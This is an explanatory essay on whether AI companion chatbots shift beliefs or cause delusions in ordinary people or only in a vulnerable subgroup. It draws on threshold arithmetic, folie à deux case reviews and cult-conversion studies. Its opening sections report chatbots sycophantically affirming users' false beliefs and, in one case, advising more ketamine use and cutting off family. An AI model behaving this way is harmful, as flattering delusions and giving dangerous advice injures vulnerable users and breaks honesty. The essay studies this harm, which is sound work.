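# How susceptible the general population is to belief change from AI companions

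## Two hypotheses about who is susceptible

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who came to hold false beliefs, some of them delusional, during long conversations with AI chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of the best-known cases, that of an accountant named Eugene Torres. Torres had no history of mental illness and used a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe, which he could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. He survived, but on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine, a dissociative anaesthetic, and cut ties with his family.

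Torres may have been unusually susceptible, or the same conversations might have had the same effect on a great many people. The original report, The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), contains details that support either hypothesis. Torres had just come out of a difficult breakup, felt fragile, and was taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug. He was also talking to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day, and the transcript of a single week runs to more than 2,000 pages. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) thought it obvious from the report that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was already unwell. Todd Essig, a psychologist interviewed for the report, compared chatbots to cigarettes, which carry a warning for everyone even though not every smoker gets cancer.

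### How many people use AI for company

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for company, emotional support or a relationship. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way, as Torres ended up doing.

How common this is depends heavily on the definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adult internet users as companion users. Its definition is broad, covering anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Only 20% of these companion users, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% of companion users had used it for romantic chat.

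Another survey gives a similar figure. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, questioned 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center and found that about half use chatbots. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4%, or more than ten million people, use them for companionship.

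### Opinions, false beliefs and delusions

The phrase "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis, and it covers too much. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a popular label for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse alongside intensive chatbot use. Most reported cases involve delusions, with few hallucinations and little of the disordered speech seen in other psychoses. Some people also apply the phrase to mania or to strong emotional dependence on a chatbot. Arguments about who is susceptible quickly go wrong unless they distinguish three things that can happen to a person's beliefs.

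The mildest form of belief change is a small shift of opinion. For example, someone who thinks the flu shot is probably safe might talk to a chatbot and come away a little less sure. Friends and newspapers also shift people's opinions this way every day.

Another kind of belief change is coming to hold a false belief with confidence, as plenty of healthy people do about something. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years to ask about his dog and his weight. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in May 2025 he asked it a question about pi, and the conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality. ChatGPT told him that he was creating a new framework, and he became very sure, wrongly, that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

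A delusion is a fixed belief that others in the person's culture find implausible. Unlike an ordinary false belief, it resists contrary evidence, but this resistance can be hard to judge from the outside. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinically experienced raters read 185 reports of harm that a support group had collected. Their agreement on whether delusions were present was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers call this moderate and suggest that short accounts written after the event often leave out how firmly the person held the belief.

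A delusional spiral is a run of exchanges in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising as the chatbot affirms it. The commonly suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate. Chandra and colleagues show mathematically that a sycophantic chatbot can drive even a perfectly rational user into such a spiral. They count a spiral as catastrophic when the user becomes at least 99% confident of something false. Their mathematics does not make that belief immune to evidence, so the proof does not establish that anyone at all could become psychotic.

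We don't yet know whether findings about one of these outcomes carry over to another. Au Yeung and colleagues favour a single spectrum, running from mild shifts in a person's tendencies and biases to overt psychiatric illness. If they are right, researchers can learn something about people at the far end from small shifts measured in a laboratory. If delusions arise by a separate route, even a large number of experiments on ordinary opinion change might not help answer the question about Torres.

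### What the two hypotheses predict

According to the fixed-subgroup hypothesis, harm occurs in people with a pre-existing trait or illness, and everyone else is safe at any realistic exposure. The trait might be a tendency towards psychosis or suggestibility, the readiness to accept and act on what another person or system communicates, although psychologists measure suggestibility in several loosely related ways. Gruber's reading of the Torres case fits this hypothesis, as does an audio feature from Psychiatric News, the American Psychiatric Association's news service, which places the worst outcomes in "a small but clearly highly vulnerable group of users".

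A more radical view is that chatbots have no effect even on vulnerable people, who would have developed delusions anyway, about something else. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that the evidence had not yet ruled this out. A transcript of a chatbot encouraging a delusion can't rule it out, because it doesn't show how the user would have fared with a different reply. A different reply might not have helped, since flat contradiction often fails to shift a delusion.

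The exposure hypothesis is that, for people in general, risk depends on the kind of interaction and rises with the amount. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, partly agrees with it in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. He thinks trouble is rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems. But he thinks it also occurs in people without them, typically after "hours and hours on end" of use that crowds out human company, sleep or even meals.

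"Amount and kind" refers to two separate quantities, exposure and intensity. Exposure is how much interaction a person has, in messages, hours, session length and weeks. Intensity is how strongly the model shows some behaviour, such as warmth or agreement, in each reply. Vie McCoy, a technology executive, measured a form of intensity by giving 38 models prompts that suggested psychosis. GPT-4o affirmed the claims 68% of the time, The New York Times reported. Intensity is also high in a relationship-seeking AI, a model that displays a personality, claims to have feelings and tries to build a bond with the user. Dose means exposure and intensity together, and both were high for Torres.

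Now suppose that everyone's use doubles next year. It matters that each existing user spends twice as many hours and nobody new signs up, because twice as many users would mean roughly twice as many cases on either hypothesis. (For the same reason, a rising count of cases settles very little.)

If the fixed-subgroup hypothesis is right, the extra hours might bring on trouble sooner in vulnerable people, or cause it in some who had so far avoided it. But the number of cases can never exceed the size of that group, because the risk to everyone else stays the same. If the exposure hypothesis is right, new cases appear among people who had shown no sign of trouble, and the beliefs of ordinary users drift further too. How many new cases appear depends on the dose-response curve, which here is the relation between hours of use and the size of the effect. Most of the effect could come in the first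 few hours, or almost none until use becomes extreme.

### A threshold on a continuous scale

Both hypotheses treat vulnerability rather crudely. A third possibility is that everybody has some, in differing amounts, and that exposure adds to it.

Geneticists usually describe this with the liability-threshold model, which they use for diseases that run in families but aren't caused by a single gene. Each person has a liability, the sum of everything that pushes them towards the illness. For delusions that might include inherited risk, early adversity, isolation, lost sleep and drug use. Liability varies smoothly across the population, as height does, and a person falls ill when the total passes a threshold. In psychiatry, Zubin and Spring proposed the similar stress-vulnerability model in 1977, in which psychosis emerges when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can adapt to. *Delusional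 Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies this model to chatbots, treating them as a new stressor that is available around the clock and can make people lose sleep and displace the friends who might have told them they were wrong.

The arithmetic is worth doing, because its result is not obvious. Let liability follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and put the threshold at 3.09. The share of people above it is

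1 − Φ(3.09) = 0.10%,

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. One person in a thousand is a made-up baseline but not a silly one: OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Next, let chatbot use raise everyone's liability by 0.5. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.5, so the share above it becomes

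1 − Φ(2.59) = 0.48%.

Out of 100,000 people, about 480 are now ill instead of 100. About 263 people must be exposed for one additional person to be harmed (the number needed to harm).

The chatbot shifted those 480 people no further than it shifted anyone else, though about 380 of them would have stayed well without it. All 480 were already in the most vulnerable half of one percent of the population before they used a chatbot, and their average liability was 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. A psychiatrist who took their histories would find troubled families, sleepless months and bad breakups, and might reasonably conclude that chatbots harm only a special group. The psychiatrist would have no reason to see the other 99,520 people, who shifted just as far but have no symptoms.

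The group also grows with use. If doubling everyone's use doubles the shift to 1.0, then 1.83% of people are over the threshold, and the additional cases per 100,000 rise from about 380 to about 1,730. The additional cases would more than quadruple because the bell curve is higher closer to its middle, so each further shift moves more people over the threshold.

These numbers are an illustration. Nobody has measured the 0.5, real people would not all move by the same amount, and a normal curve is unreliable in its far tail. If a group of very vulnerable people were beyond the threshold and everyone else were far below it, the same shift would create no new cases, and the fixed-subgroup hypothesis would be correct. Which hypothesis is right therefore depends on how many people are just below the threshold and how far realistic use moves them.

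### What evidence could decide it

Until recently there was very little evidence about who is susceptible. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, none of which was an experiment on people. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

Experiments matter because heavy use and vulnerability tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The review *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* notes that it is equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, and that the use then makes things worse. Torres's 16-hour days may have been a cause of his state, a symptom of it, or both. If researchers randomly assign who gets the chatbot, or the more agreeable version of it, prior vulnerability cannot explain a difference between the groups.

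The drawback is that delusions are rare. A trial would need a little over 3,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.48%. Also, no ethics committee would let researchers wait for delusions to develop. Trials therefore measure milder outcomes, and how much these reveal about delusions depends on whether both lie on a single spectrum.

Researchers can also measure effect modification, which means that the same exposure has a larger effect in one group of people than in another. Hudon and Stip call for studies of this kind, crossing hours of use with traits such as trauma history or disturbed sleep. It is tempting to think that a larger effect in vulnerable people would vindicate the fixed-subgroup hypothesis. It would not, because the threshold model predicts the same thing. Compare the population above with a higher-risk group whose average liability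 is one standard deviation greater:

| Added by chatbot use | Ill, average liability 0 | Ill, average liability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10% | 1.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.48% | 5.59% |
| 1.0 | 1.83% | 13.79% |

The first 0.5 increase in liability is the same for everyone, but it adds 0.38 percentage points in one group and 3.76 in the other, a tenfold difference. The effect in people at low risk is the key result, because the fixed-subgroup hypothesis requires it to be zero.

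One well-documented case in a person with none of the proposed traits would refute the strict version of the fixed-subgroup hypothesis, while the threshold model predicts many such cases. If 5% of people belong to the higher-risk group in the table and chatbot use adds 0.5 to everyone, about 62% of all cases come from the other 95%, because that group is so much larger.

But the absence of a recorded sign is weak evidence that someone was not vulnerable. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 54.7% of people describing their own experience had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, against 8.9% of those whom a relative, partner or friend described. The two figures are not comparable, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Conversely, someone who looks for a weakness after the event will nearly always find one, as Gruber did in Torres's medicine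 cabinet, and a hypothesis that counts every victim as vulnerable because they became a victim cannot be disproved. To test whether a trait makes people susceptible, researchers have to name it in advance and measure it before the heavy use begins.

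## Shared delusions between people (folie à deux)

Psychiatrists have long known that one person can take on another's delusion. Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna (2026) describe a recent Hungarian case in *Folie à deux*. A 68-year-old retired seamstress and her 38-year-old son came into hospital with the same delusions about their bodies. Both were refusing solid food and had lost weight. They lived together in rural isolation, and the mother's psychiatric history went back to 2005.

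Folie à deux is French for "madness of two". The person who has the delusion first is the primary, and the person who adopts it is the secondary. Secondaries offer a way to test the two hypotheses without chatbots, because they spend months or years, often with little other company, beside someone who affirms a false belief every day. The test is whether ordinary people also adopt the delusion, or only people with an illness or impairment of their own.

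### From a French case description to ICD-11

Jules Baillarger reported the disorder in 1860, and Lasègue and Falret named it in 1877. *Folie a Deux*, a case report from a medical ward, lists the three conditions they set. A more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive and less intelligent one. The two live closely together without outside influence. The delusion is somewhat plausible because it draws on experiences, hopes and fears they share. Since the original account includes both a weak recipient and a closed household, it can't separate their effects on whether the recipient adopts the delusion.

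In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and described four types. StatPearls, an online medical reference work, defines them roughly as follows:

- Folie imposée (imposed psychosis): someone with a psychosis passes a delusion to someone without one, who soon loses it when the two separate.
- Folie communiquée (communicated psychosis): the secondary resists for a long time, then gives in and keeps the delusion even after separation.
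- Folie simultanée (simultaneous psychosis): two predisposed people develop the same psychosis together.
- Folie induite (induced psychosis): someone who already has a psychosis adopts new delusions from another person with one.

Imposed and communicated psychosis affect people who had no psychosis before, as the exposure hypothesis predicts, while simultaneous and induced psychosis occur only in people who were already predisposed or ill.

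Neither of the main diagnostic manuals now treats folie à deux as a separate disorder. The American manual, the DSM, called it shared paranoid disorder in its third edition and shared psychotic disorder in its fourth, and dropped it from the fifth. Under DSM-5, a secondary who meets the ordinary criteria for delusional disorder gets that diagnosis, and a residual category covers the others. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 had an "induced delusional disorder", which ICD-11 folds into delusional disorder, as *Psychotic disorders in ICD-11* explains. The ICD-11 definition, reproduced in CISMeF's *Delusional disorder*, requires a delusion that lasts at least three months but sets no condition on how it arose.

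The old diagnosis had been in doubt for some time. It was based on the assumption that the secondary, the person who adopts the other's delusion, was otherwise well, but reviewers kept finding secondaries who were not.

### Who the secondaries were

Most of the numbers come from two reviews. Silveira and Seeman (1995) collected 61 pairs published between 1942 and 1993. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, added 42 pairs from 1993 to 2005 and compared the two series.

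| | 1942–1993 (61 pairs) | 1993–2005 (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Married or cohabiting couples | 18 | 22 |
| Parent and child | 19 | 8 |
| Siblings | 18 | 11 |
| Friends | 6 | 1 |
| Pair socially isolated | 53 | 27 |
| Secondary had another diagnosis | 48 | 12 |
| Secondary had a family history of psychiatric illness | 33 | 12 |
| Secondary had an earlier psychiatric history | not collected | 5 |

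Some of the older counts are doubtful. Other summaries of the 1995 review say about two-thirds of pairs were isolated, well below 53 out of 61 (87%). Arnone and colleagues also list 54 of the earlier secondaries as having "pure" shared delusional disorder and 48 as having a second condition such as dementia, depression or intellectual disability. Those two counts can't both be correct as labelled. The later figure of 12 in 42 is more reliable. Of those 12 secondaries, six had schizophrenia, three depression, two bipolar disorder and one a cognitive impairment.

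The length of the relationship should be the closest measure of exposure available here. StatPearls lists a long relationship as a risk factor, but the 2006 figures from Arnone and colleagues are hard to believe. They report an average association of about 31 months and a maximum of 81, although a quarter of the pairs were siblings, most of them middle-aged. They also report an average exposure to the primary's psychosis of 73 months, which is longer than the average association. The two rows may have been swapped. Either way, exposure typically lasted for years, but these figures can't support a dose-response curve.

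### Vulnerability or closeness?

Arnone and colleagues take a view close to the fixed-subgroup hypothesis. They suggest that living with the primary may only have determined when illness began in susceptible people "who would have developed a psychiatric disorder anyway". Their main evidence is that secondaries resembled primaries, with no statistically significant difference in psychiatric history or family history.

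This test can't show that primaries and secondaries were alike. Ten primaries had an earlier psychiatric history and only five secondaries did, but with 42 pairs even a twofold difference fails to reach significance. The family histories are also weak evidence, because 19 of the 42 pairs were blood relatives, and a woman whose sister has schizophrenia has a family history of psychiatric illness by definition. Mentjox, van Houten and Kooiman, in *Induced psychotic disorder*, reviewed case reports published since 1974 and found no further indication that secondaries had a hereditary predisposition.

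Couples are more informative, because they share a home without sharing a family tree. They made up more than half of the later series. (People with psychiatric disorders do tend to marry one another, so a spouse isn't a random member of the public either.)

The strict fixed-subgroup hypothesis also has to explain why 30 of the 42 later secondaries had no diagnosis apart from the shared delusion. One possible explanation is that they had weaker personalities. StatPearls describes the typical secondary as introverted, emotionally immature and often dependent, and Arnone and colleagues count five passive ones. But the psychiatrists who described them this way first met the secondaries after they had accepted someone else's delusion. A man who has deferred to a deluded wife for six years will probably seem passive to a psychiatrist, whatever he was like before.

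The secondary's position can sometimes explain much of why they share a delusion, even when they have no illness of their own. Joseph Pierre, in *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause "Digital Folie à Deux"* (2026), recalls a woman with schizophrenia whom his hospital admitted along with her 10-year-old son. The boy had few social contacts besides his mother and no real symptoms of mental illness, but he believed what she told him. The child was the secondary in about three-quarters of the parent–child pairs in the 1995 review. Trusting a parent makes children easier to persuade, but it would be odd to call that trust a psychiatric vulnerability.

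Most pairs are isolated, which leaves the secondary with nobody to check the belief against. This seems to support the exposure hypothesis, but the delusion may also cause the isolation. Persecutory delusions are the most common kind in both series, and people who think their neighbours are plotting against them stop seeing those neighbours. *Folie À Trois* describes a patient who was too paranoid to use a cell phone and could name no source of support except her sister. The sister shared her delusions, as did another patient on the psychiatric ward, who was not a relative but was also not representative of the general population.

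### What happened after separation

If a secondary's delusion depends on the primary, it should fade once the two live apart. Psychiatrists traditionally regarded separation as the cure.

*Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* provides an unusually good test of this because the twins, who had lived together since birth, were separated more than once. The secondary twin had a diagnosis of schizophrenia for ten years, yet according to all her earlier records, her symptoms cleared shortly after the sisters were separated, while the primary twin's continued. The case suggests that vulnerability and exposure can act together, since the secondary twin had a serious psychiatric diagnosis and still seems to have needed her sister's company to stay delusional.

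Larger collections of cases give conflicting evidence on whether separation helps. Mentjox and colleagues found that separation gave better short-term results than leaving the pair together, particularly for children, though authors seldom reported long-term outcomes. *Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (2019) covers 30 families, in which 42 children had adopted another person's delusion and six had passed one on. Of the 45 children with usable records, 18 were initially separated from the adults involved, and their symptoms had the same outcome as those of the children who stayed.

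Neither comparison was randomised. If clinicians separate the most worrying pairs first, a real benefit of separation might not show in the figures. Separation also tends to come with hospital admission and antipsychotic drugs, which could produce an apparent benefit even if separation itself did nothing.

We can't tell from the reviews how often separation alone was enough. In the later series, Arnone and colleagues count eight secondaries treated with separation alone, 13 with separation and medication, and 26 with medication alone. These add up to 47 treatments for 42 people, so the categories must overlap. Doctors chose separation alone for those eight, and the review doesn't report how many recovered. The 13 who also took medication don't show that separation alone would have failed, because their doctors didn't wait to see whether it would work. Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005),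 in *Folie à deux*, concluded from two cases and a brief literature review that most patients need several treatments.

The diagnosis is also circular. StatPearls advises clinicians to consider a different diagnosis if the delusion persists after separation. That is sensible advice for treating a patient, but if clinicians follow it, the cases that separation didn't cure will no longer be counted as folie à deux, and separation will seem to cure the disorder almost by definition.

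Even if many secondaries do stay deluded after separation, this might not be the strong sign of a biological contribution that Arnone and colleagues take it to be. A belief can outlast its cause, and delusions are especially likely to. Someone who resisted for years before giving in, as in communicated psychosis, may have rebuilt their life around the belief by the time a psychiatrist intervenes.

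### The relatives who never shared the delusion

All of this evidence comes from people who became deluded, and *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* points out that the literature is almost entirely case reports. To find out how susceptible people are, researchers would also need to know how many people live with a deluded relative and never come to share the delusion. Andrea and colleagues write that there is too little information on this. The closest figure to a rate is an estimate that folie à deux accounts for 1.7% to 2.6% of psychiatric admissions, but this doesn't measure how many at-risk relatives develop it.

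Without this denominator even the figures on isolation are hard to interpret. In the later series 27 pairs were isolated and 15 were not, which gives odds of 27/15 = 1.8. Now imagine a comparison group of households where someone has a delusion and nobody else has taken it over. If 20% of those households are isolated, their odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the odds ratio is

1.8 / 0.25 = 7.2,

a very strong association. If 64% of them are isolated, the ratio is about 1 and isolation has no association with sharing the delusion at all. Both percentages are invented, because nobody has collected the real one.

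Ordinary experience suggests that most relatives of people with delusions don't adopt them. Relatives are often the ones who call the doctor, and psychiatrists rely on them to find out what is true. So most people remain unconvinced after years of living with a sincere and insistent believer, which counts against any simple version of the exposure hypothesis. But many of these relatives go out to work, have friends and argue back. Settling the matter would require evidence about people who kept their own view after spending just as long in a household as closed as those where delusions were shared.

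Striking cases are also more likely to be published, which may be why five of the eleven sibling pairs in the later series were twins. Psychiatrists can miss less obvious cases, since they may treat the primary without learning that someone at home shares the delusion. A healthy husband who believes his wife's account of the neighbours but never acts on it will not appear in a journal. Of the 42 secondaries in the later series, 22 were inpatients. Published cases therefore probably make secondaries look more ill than they are, which biases the evidence towards the fixed-subgroup hypothesis.

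### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other in a similar way, through a feedback loop. A heavy user like Eugene Torres resembles a secondary in a closed household because one source affirms the belief all day and few other people are around to question it.

Pierre also likens the chatbot cases to folie à deux because hallucinations are not prominent in either. The case reviews only partly support this. Arnone and colleagues found reports of hallucinations in 25 of the 42 later pairs, and *Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* gives a figure of 27% for children who had adopted another person's delusion. If hallucinations are rarer in the chatbot cases, either the two conditions differ or the people who adopted delusions in the case reports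 were more often psychotic in their own right.

A more serious problem with the comparison is who plays which role. In folie à deux, the primary brings the delusion and the secondary accepts it. With a chatbot, the user usually supplies the first idea. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reports that, in transcripts, users' messages tended to drive the sharp rises in delusional content, while the chatbot's replies tended to keep it going. In that respect, the user is the primary and the chatbot is an extremely agreeable secondary. The traits that psychiatrists attribute to secondaries, such as passivity and dependence, may therefore be of little use in identifying vulnerable users who start a grand theory of their own and find it praised.

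Pierre, who has read such chat logs, thinks there is no clear primary or secondary and the user and chatbot build the delusion together. Human pairs sometimes come close to this. Mentjox and colleagues describe a family in which the roles reversed, and they criticise the diagnostic criteria of the time for assuming that influence runs only one way.

A chatbot also has no conviction of its own. Dohnány and colleagues make no strong claim that chatbots have beliefs, and use the word as shorthand for their capacity to play the role of someone who does. They note that chatbots reverse their position too readily when challenged, and that a dissatisfied user can give new instructions or start a fresh conversation. Someone with a deluded parent or spouse has no such options. A chatbot is therefore the less dangerous companion for a user who has doubts, since one sceptical question may be enough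 to get a different answer. A user without doubts is worse off than the primary in a case of communicated psychosis, whose partner at least resisted the delusion for a long time.

The evidence on separation may therefore not apply to chatbots. Separating a secondary from the primary removes the origin of the delusion, whereas taking away a chatbot removes the affirmation but leaves the idea with the user, who had it first.

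People also have more choice about talking to a chatbot than about living with a deluded relative. A child has no say in living with a deluded mother, and a wife whose husband becomes deluded after twenty years of marriage didn't choose him for his delusions. Chatbot users choose whether to continue each conversation, and those who do may already have been inclined to believe what the chatbot tells them.

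## Who joins cults and who stays

Research on cult recruitment includes data on how many people were exposed to a group's persuasion, which the literature on folie à deux lacks. In the late 1970s, researchers followed people who had spent days with a highly persuasive group and counted how many went home unconverted.

The group was the Unification Church, whose founder, Sun Myung Moon, presented himself to followers as the new Messiah. Outsiders called its members Moonies and often assumed that the church had brainwashed them. (Sociologists tend to avoid the word "cult" and write "new religious movement" instead.)

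### How many workshop guests joined

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tracked more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. She recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Two years after the workshop, 4% of guests were full-time members, according to Sexton's *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (1984), a review of Barker's book on the study, *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

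This happened despite the hosts' efforts to recruit guests. They showered guests with affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important information about the church. Sexton also reports that 18% of American members didn't realise whose church it was until after they had joined.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter did a similar study of 104 potential converts in the United States at around the same time, and Barker describes his results as remarkably similar to hers. If about a tenth of his guests joined, only about ten people did, which makes any comparison between them and the rest rough.

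Joining is also an imperfect measure of influence. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984), an anthropologist describes attending a three-day workshop in California under an assumed identity. She expected brainwashing and didn't find it, but she was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her. She would count as a non-joiner, even though the workshop had some effect on her while she was on her guard.

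People can also join a cult without changing their beliefs much. Balch and Taylor (1977) studied a UFO cult whose recruits usually joined after less than six hours' contact with its two leaders or their followers. The recruits already belonged to an occult subculture in which following a pair of prophets made sense, so joining took little change in belief. Some active members continued to doubt the leaders' teaching privately.

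### What set joiners apart

Psychological tests only weakly distinguish people who join cults from those who don't, which is evidence against a fixed vulnerable group. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, report Galanter's finding that workshop guests who joined the church had a stronger need for affiliation and fewer outside ties than guests who didn't. The guests as a whole scored lower on well-being than a matched group of non-members, so the workshops were already drawing unhappier people than average.

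Barker compared members with workshop guests who hadn't joined and with a control group that had no connection to the church. BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, lists questionnaires from 224 British members and 217 workshop guests. Members were mostly middle-class and in their twenties, no less educated than the controls and no more mentally disturbed. Nothing strongly marked them as suggestible. Their happiness and self-confidence tended to have dipped later in life than is usual. They differed most from other people in how they described their ideals when they met the church, saying they had wanted "something" but did not know what. British members resembled the British controls more than they resembled American members.

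Barker (1986) reviewed the field in *Religious Movements* and found that tests comparing converts with the general population had produced little evidence that converts were abnormally weak. Some clinical psychologists disputed these results because they believed they could recognise a distinct psychological illness that cults cause.

Tests of established members can miss distress they had before joining, though. Galanter also found that joining a group of this kind tends to relieve distress, so members could have arrived in a poor state and still look normal a year later. His workshop guests, whom he tested before they had joined, had low well-being, which fits this explanation. The evidence therefore rules out the idea that most joiners were seriously ill, but not that many were going through a difficult period.

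### Lofland and Stark's model of conversion

The best-known account of how these factors combine comes from the church's first years in America. John Lofland observed a group of early followers from 1962 to 1963, when it had 21 converts. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) proposed seven conditions, all necessary for full conversion. It compares them to a funnel, because each one reduces the number of people who might still convert.

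Three conditions describe the person before contact: they feel lasting and acute tension, habitually look for religious solutions, and see themselves as a religious seeker. The others concern the situation. The person meets the group at a turning point, such as a move or a failed exam, and forms an emotional bond with a member. Their ties to outsiders are weak or fail to hold them back. The last condition is intensive interaction, by which the sociologists mean daily and even hourly access to committed members.

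In Lofland and Stark's account, belief usually comes after friendship. They describe conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". One convert, a graduate student they call Lester, turned his life over to the group's missionary, "Miss Lee", weeks before he could reconcile her doctrine with his intellect.

Outside ties could reverse the process. A newly married student was starting to accept the doctrine, but his wife couldn't accept it. He tearfully told the group he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. It took him months to lose the belief completely.

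The last condition is the most relevant to the exposure hypothesis. Five of Miss Lee's followers professed belief for many months but did little about it. They committed themselves fully only after she moved into the home of two of them, a few dozen yards from two of the others. Another woman kept her private apartment for 11 months before moving into the group's communal house. Within two months she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication. These are before-and-after comparisons in the same people, which makes them better evidence than most. But someone who agrees to move in has usually become more committed already.

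Lofland and Stark built the model from the same converts they then said it fitted, which is an obvious weakness. Several of those converts were also unusual. Miss Lee, Lester and a housewife called Bertha had all had hallucinations before they met the group. Barker's ordinary young Britons joined a much larger and better-known church, and a small group expecting the world to end by 1967 may have attracted different people.

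### Later tests of the model

In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted daily but kept their homes and jobs. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and he and Phillips analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper. Greil and Rudy compared case studies of ten religious groups, including this one. The middle column below shows the number of groups in which Greil and Rudy judged each condition clearly present.

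| Condition | Groups, out of ten | Nichiren Shoshu (Snow and Phillips) |
|---|---|---|
| Acutely felt tension | 7 | Common in testimonies, but no control group |
| Religious way of solving problems | 6 | Not necessary |
| Religious seeker | 6 | At least 78% were not |
| Turning point | 5 | Often identified only in hindsight |
| Bond with a member | 8 | 82% already knew their recruiter |
| Weak outside ties | 6 | Outside ties often grew stronger |
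| Intensive interaction | 9 | Essential |

The personal conditions do not predict well who joins. The Buddhist converts recalled an average of three problems each from before they joined, and 48% mentioned trouble in their marriages or other relationships. But such problems were also common in the general population. In a 1957 survey of American adults, about 41% reported marital problems and 75% had found it difficult to raise their children. A study of Catholic Pentecostals that did use a matched comparison group found that converts had experienced no more tension than the others.

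Memory adds to the problem, because a convert who now believes that life before the movement was empty will remember it that way. Snow and Phillips therefore suspect that the tension and turning points converts report are partly products of conversion. The same doubt applies to anyone who says, after a chatbot delusion, that they were lost beforehand.

Weak outside ties matter in some groups but not in others. Greil and Rudy found weak ties mainly in groups that the public stigmatised and whose members had to abandon their old lives. Nichiren Shoshu was fairly respectable and wanted members to bring in their friends, so it had no reason to cut members off from them.

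That leaves emotional bonds and intensive interaction, which both papers regard as essential. It would be a stretch to call this a measured effect of exposure, however. An active member of a movement is someone who spends a great deal of time with other members, so a study of active members will find intensive interaction almost by definition. None of these studies shows how many people had the same amount of contact and walked away. (Lofland at first called the model universal. He later maintained that he had never meant it for wider use, as Breschel notes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*.)

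### The dispute over brainwashing

The brainwashing theory is an extreme form of the exposure hypothesis. If the right techniques can convert nearly anyone, converts need not have anything in common.

The theory goes back to research on Chinese "thought reform" in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton studied 40 people who had gone through it, and the psychologist Edgar Schein studied 15 American civilians who had been prisoners in China. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, later argued that cults achieve similar results without imprisoning recruits, by using affection and guilt to manipulate them. In the 1980s she chaired an American Psychological Association task force on "deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control", known as DIMPAC. In its report, the task force argued that cults use such methods and do serious harm.

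In May 1987 the association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said it didn't have enough information to take a position on brainwashing, though opponents of the theory have often cited the rejection as the profession's verdict.

The sociologist James Richardson argues against the theory in *A critique of brainwashing claims*. He points out that even Lifton and Schein, whose subjects were physically coerced, mostly found changes in behaviour and little lasting change in belief. The new religions also stayed small. More than 57,000 young people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but it ended up with about 3,000 adult members. Richardson also thinks most recruits were active seekers who used the groups to change themselves.

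The best reply from defenders of the mind-control theory is that no serious proponent claimed the techniques work on everyone, and that a drug still works if it helps one patient in ten. They add that 4% is a remarkably high rate if it means people giving up their careers after a short workshop. Some also think mind control is better at keeping members than at recruiting them, but this is harder to reconcile with Barker's figures, because about 60% of the joiners she studied had left within two years.

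Both sides' evidence had weaknesses. Barker notes that supporters of the theory relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been through "deprogramming", in which hired men kidnapped a convert and held them until they renounced the group. These people described their groups much more harshly than members who had left on their own did. Some scholars on the other side accepted invitations to conferences that the Unification Church paid for, and Barker publicly defended attending. However, a British research council funded her study, and its main figures are simple counts.

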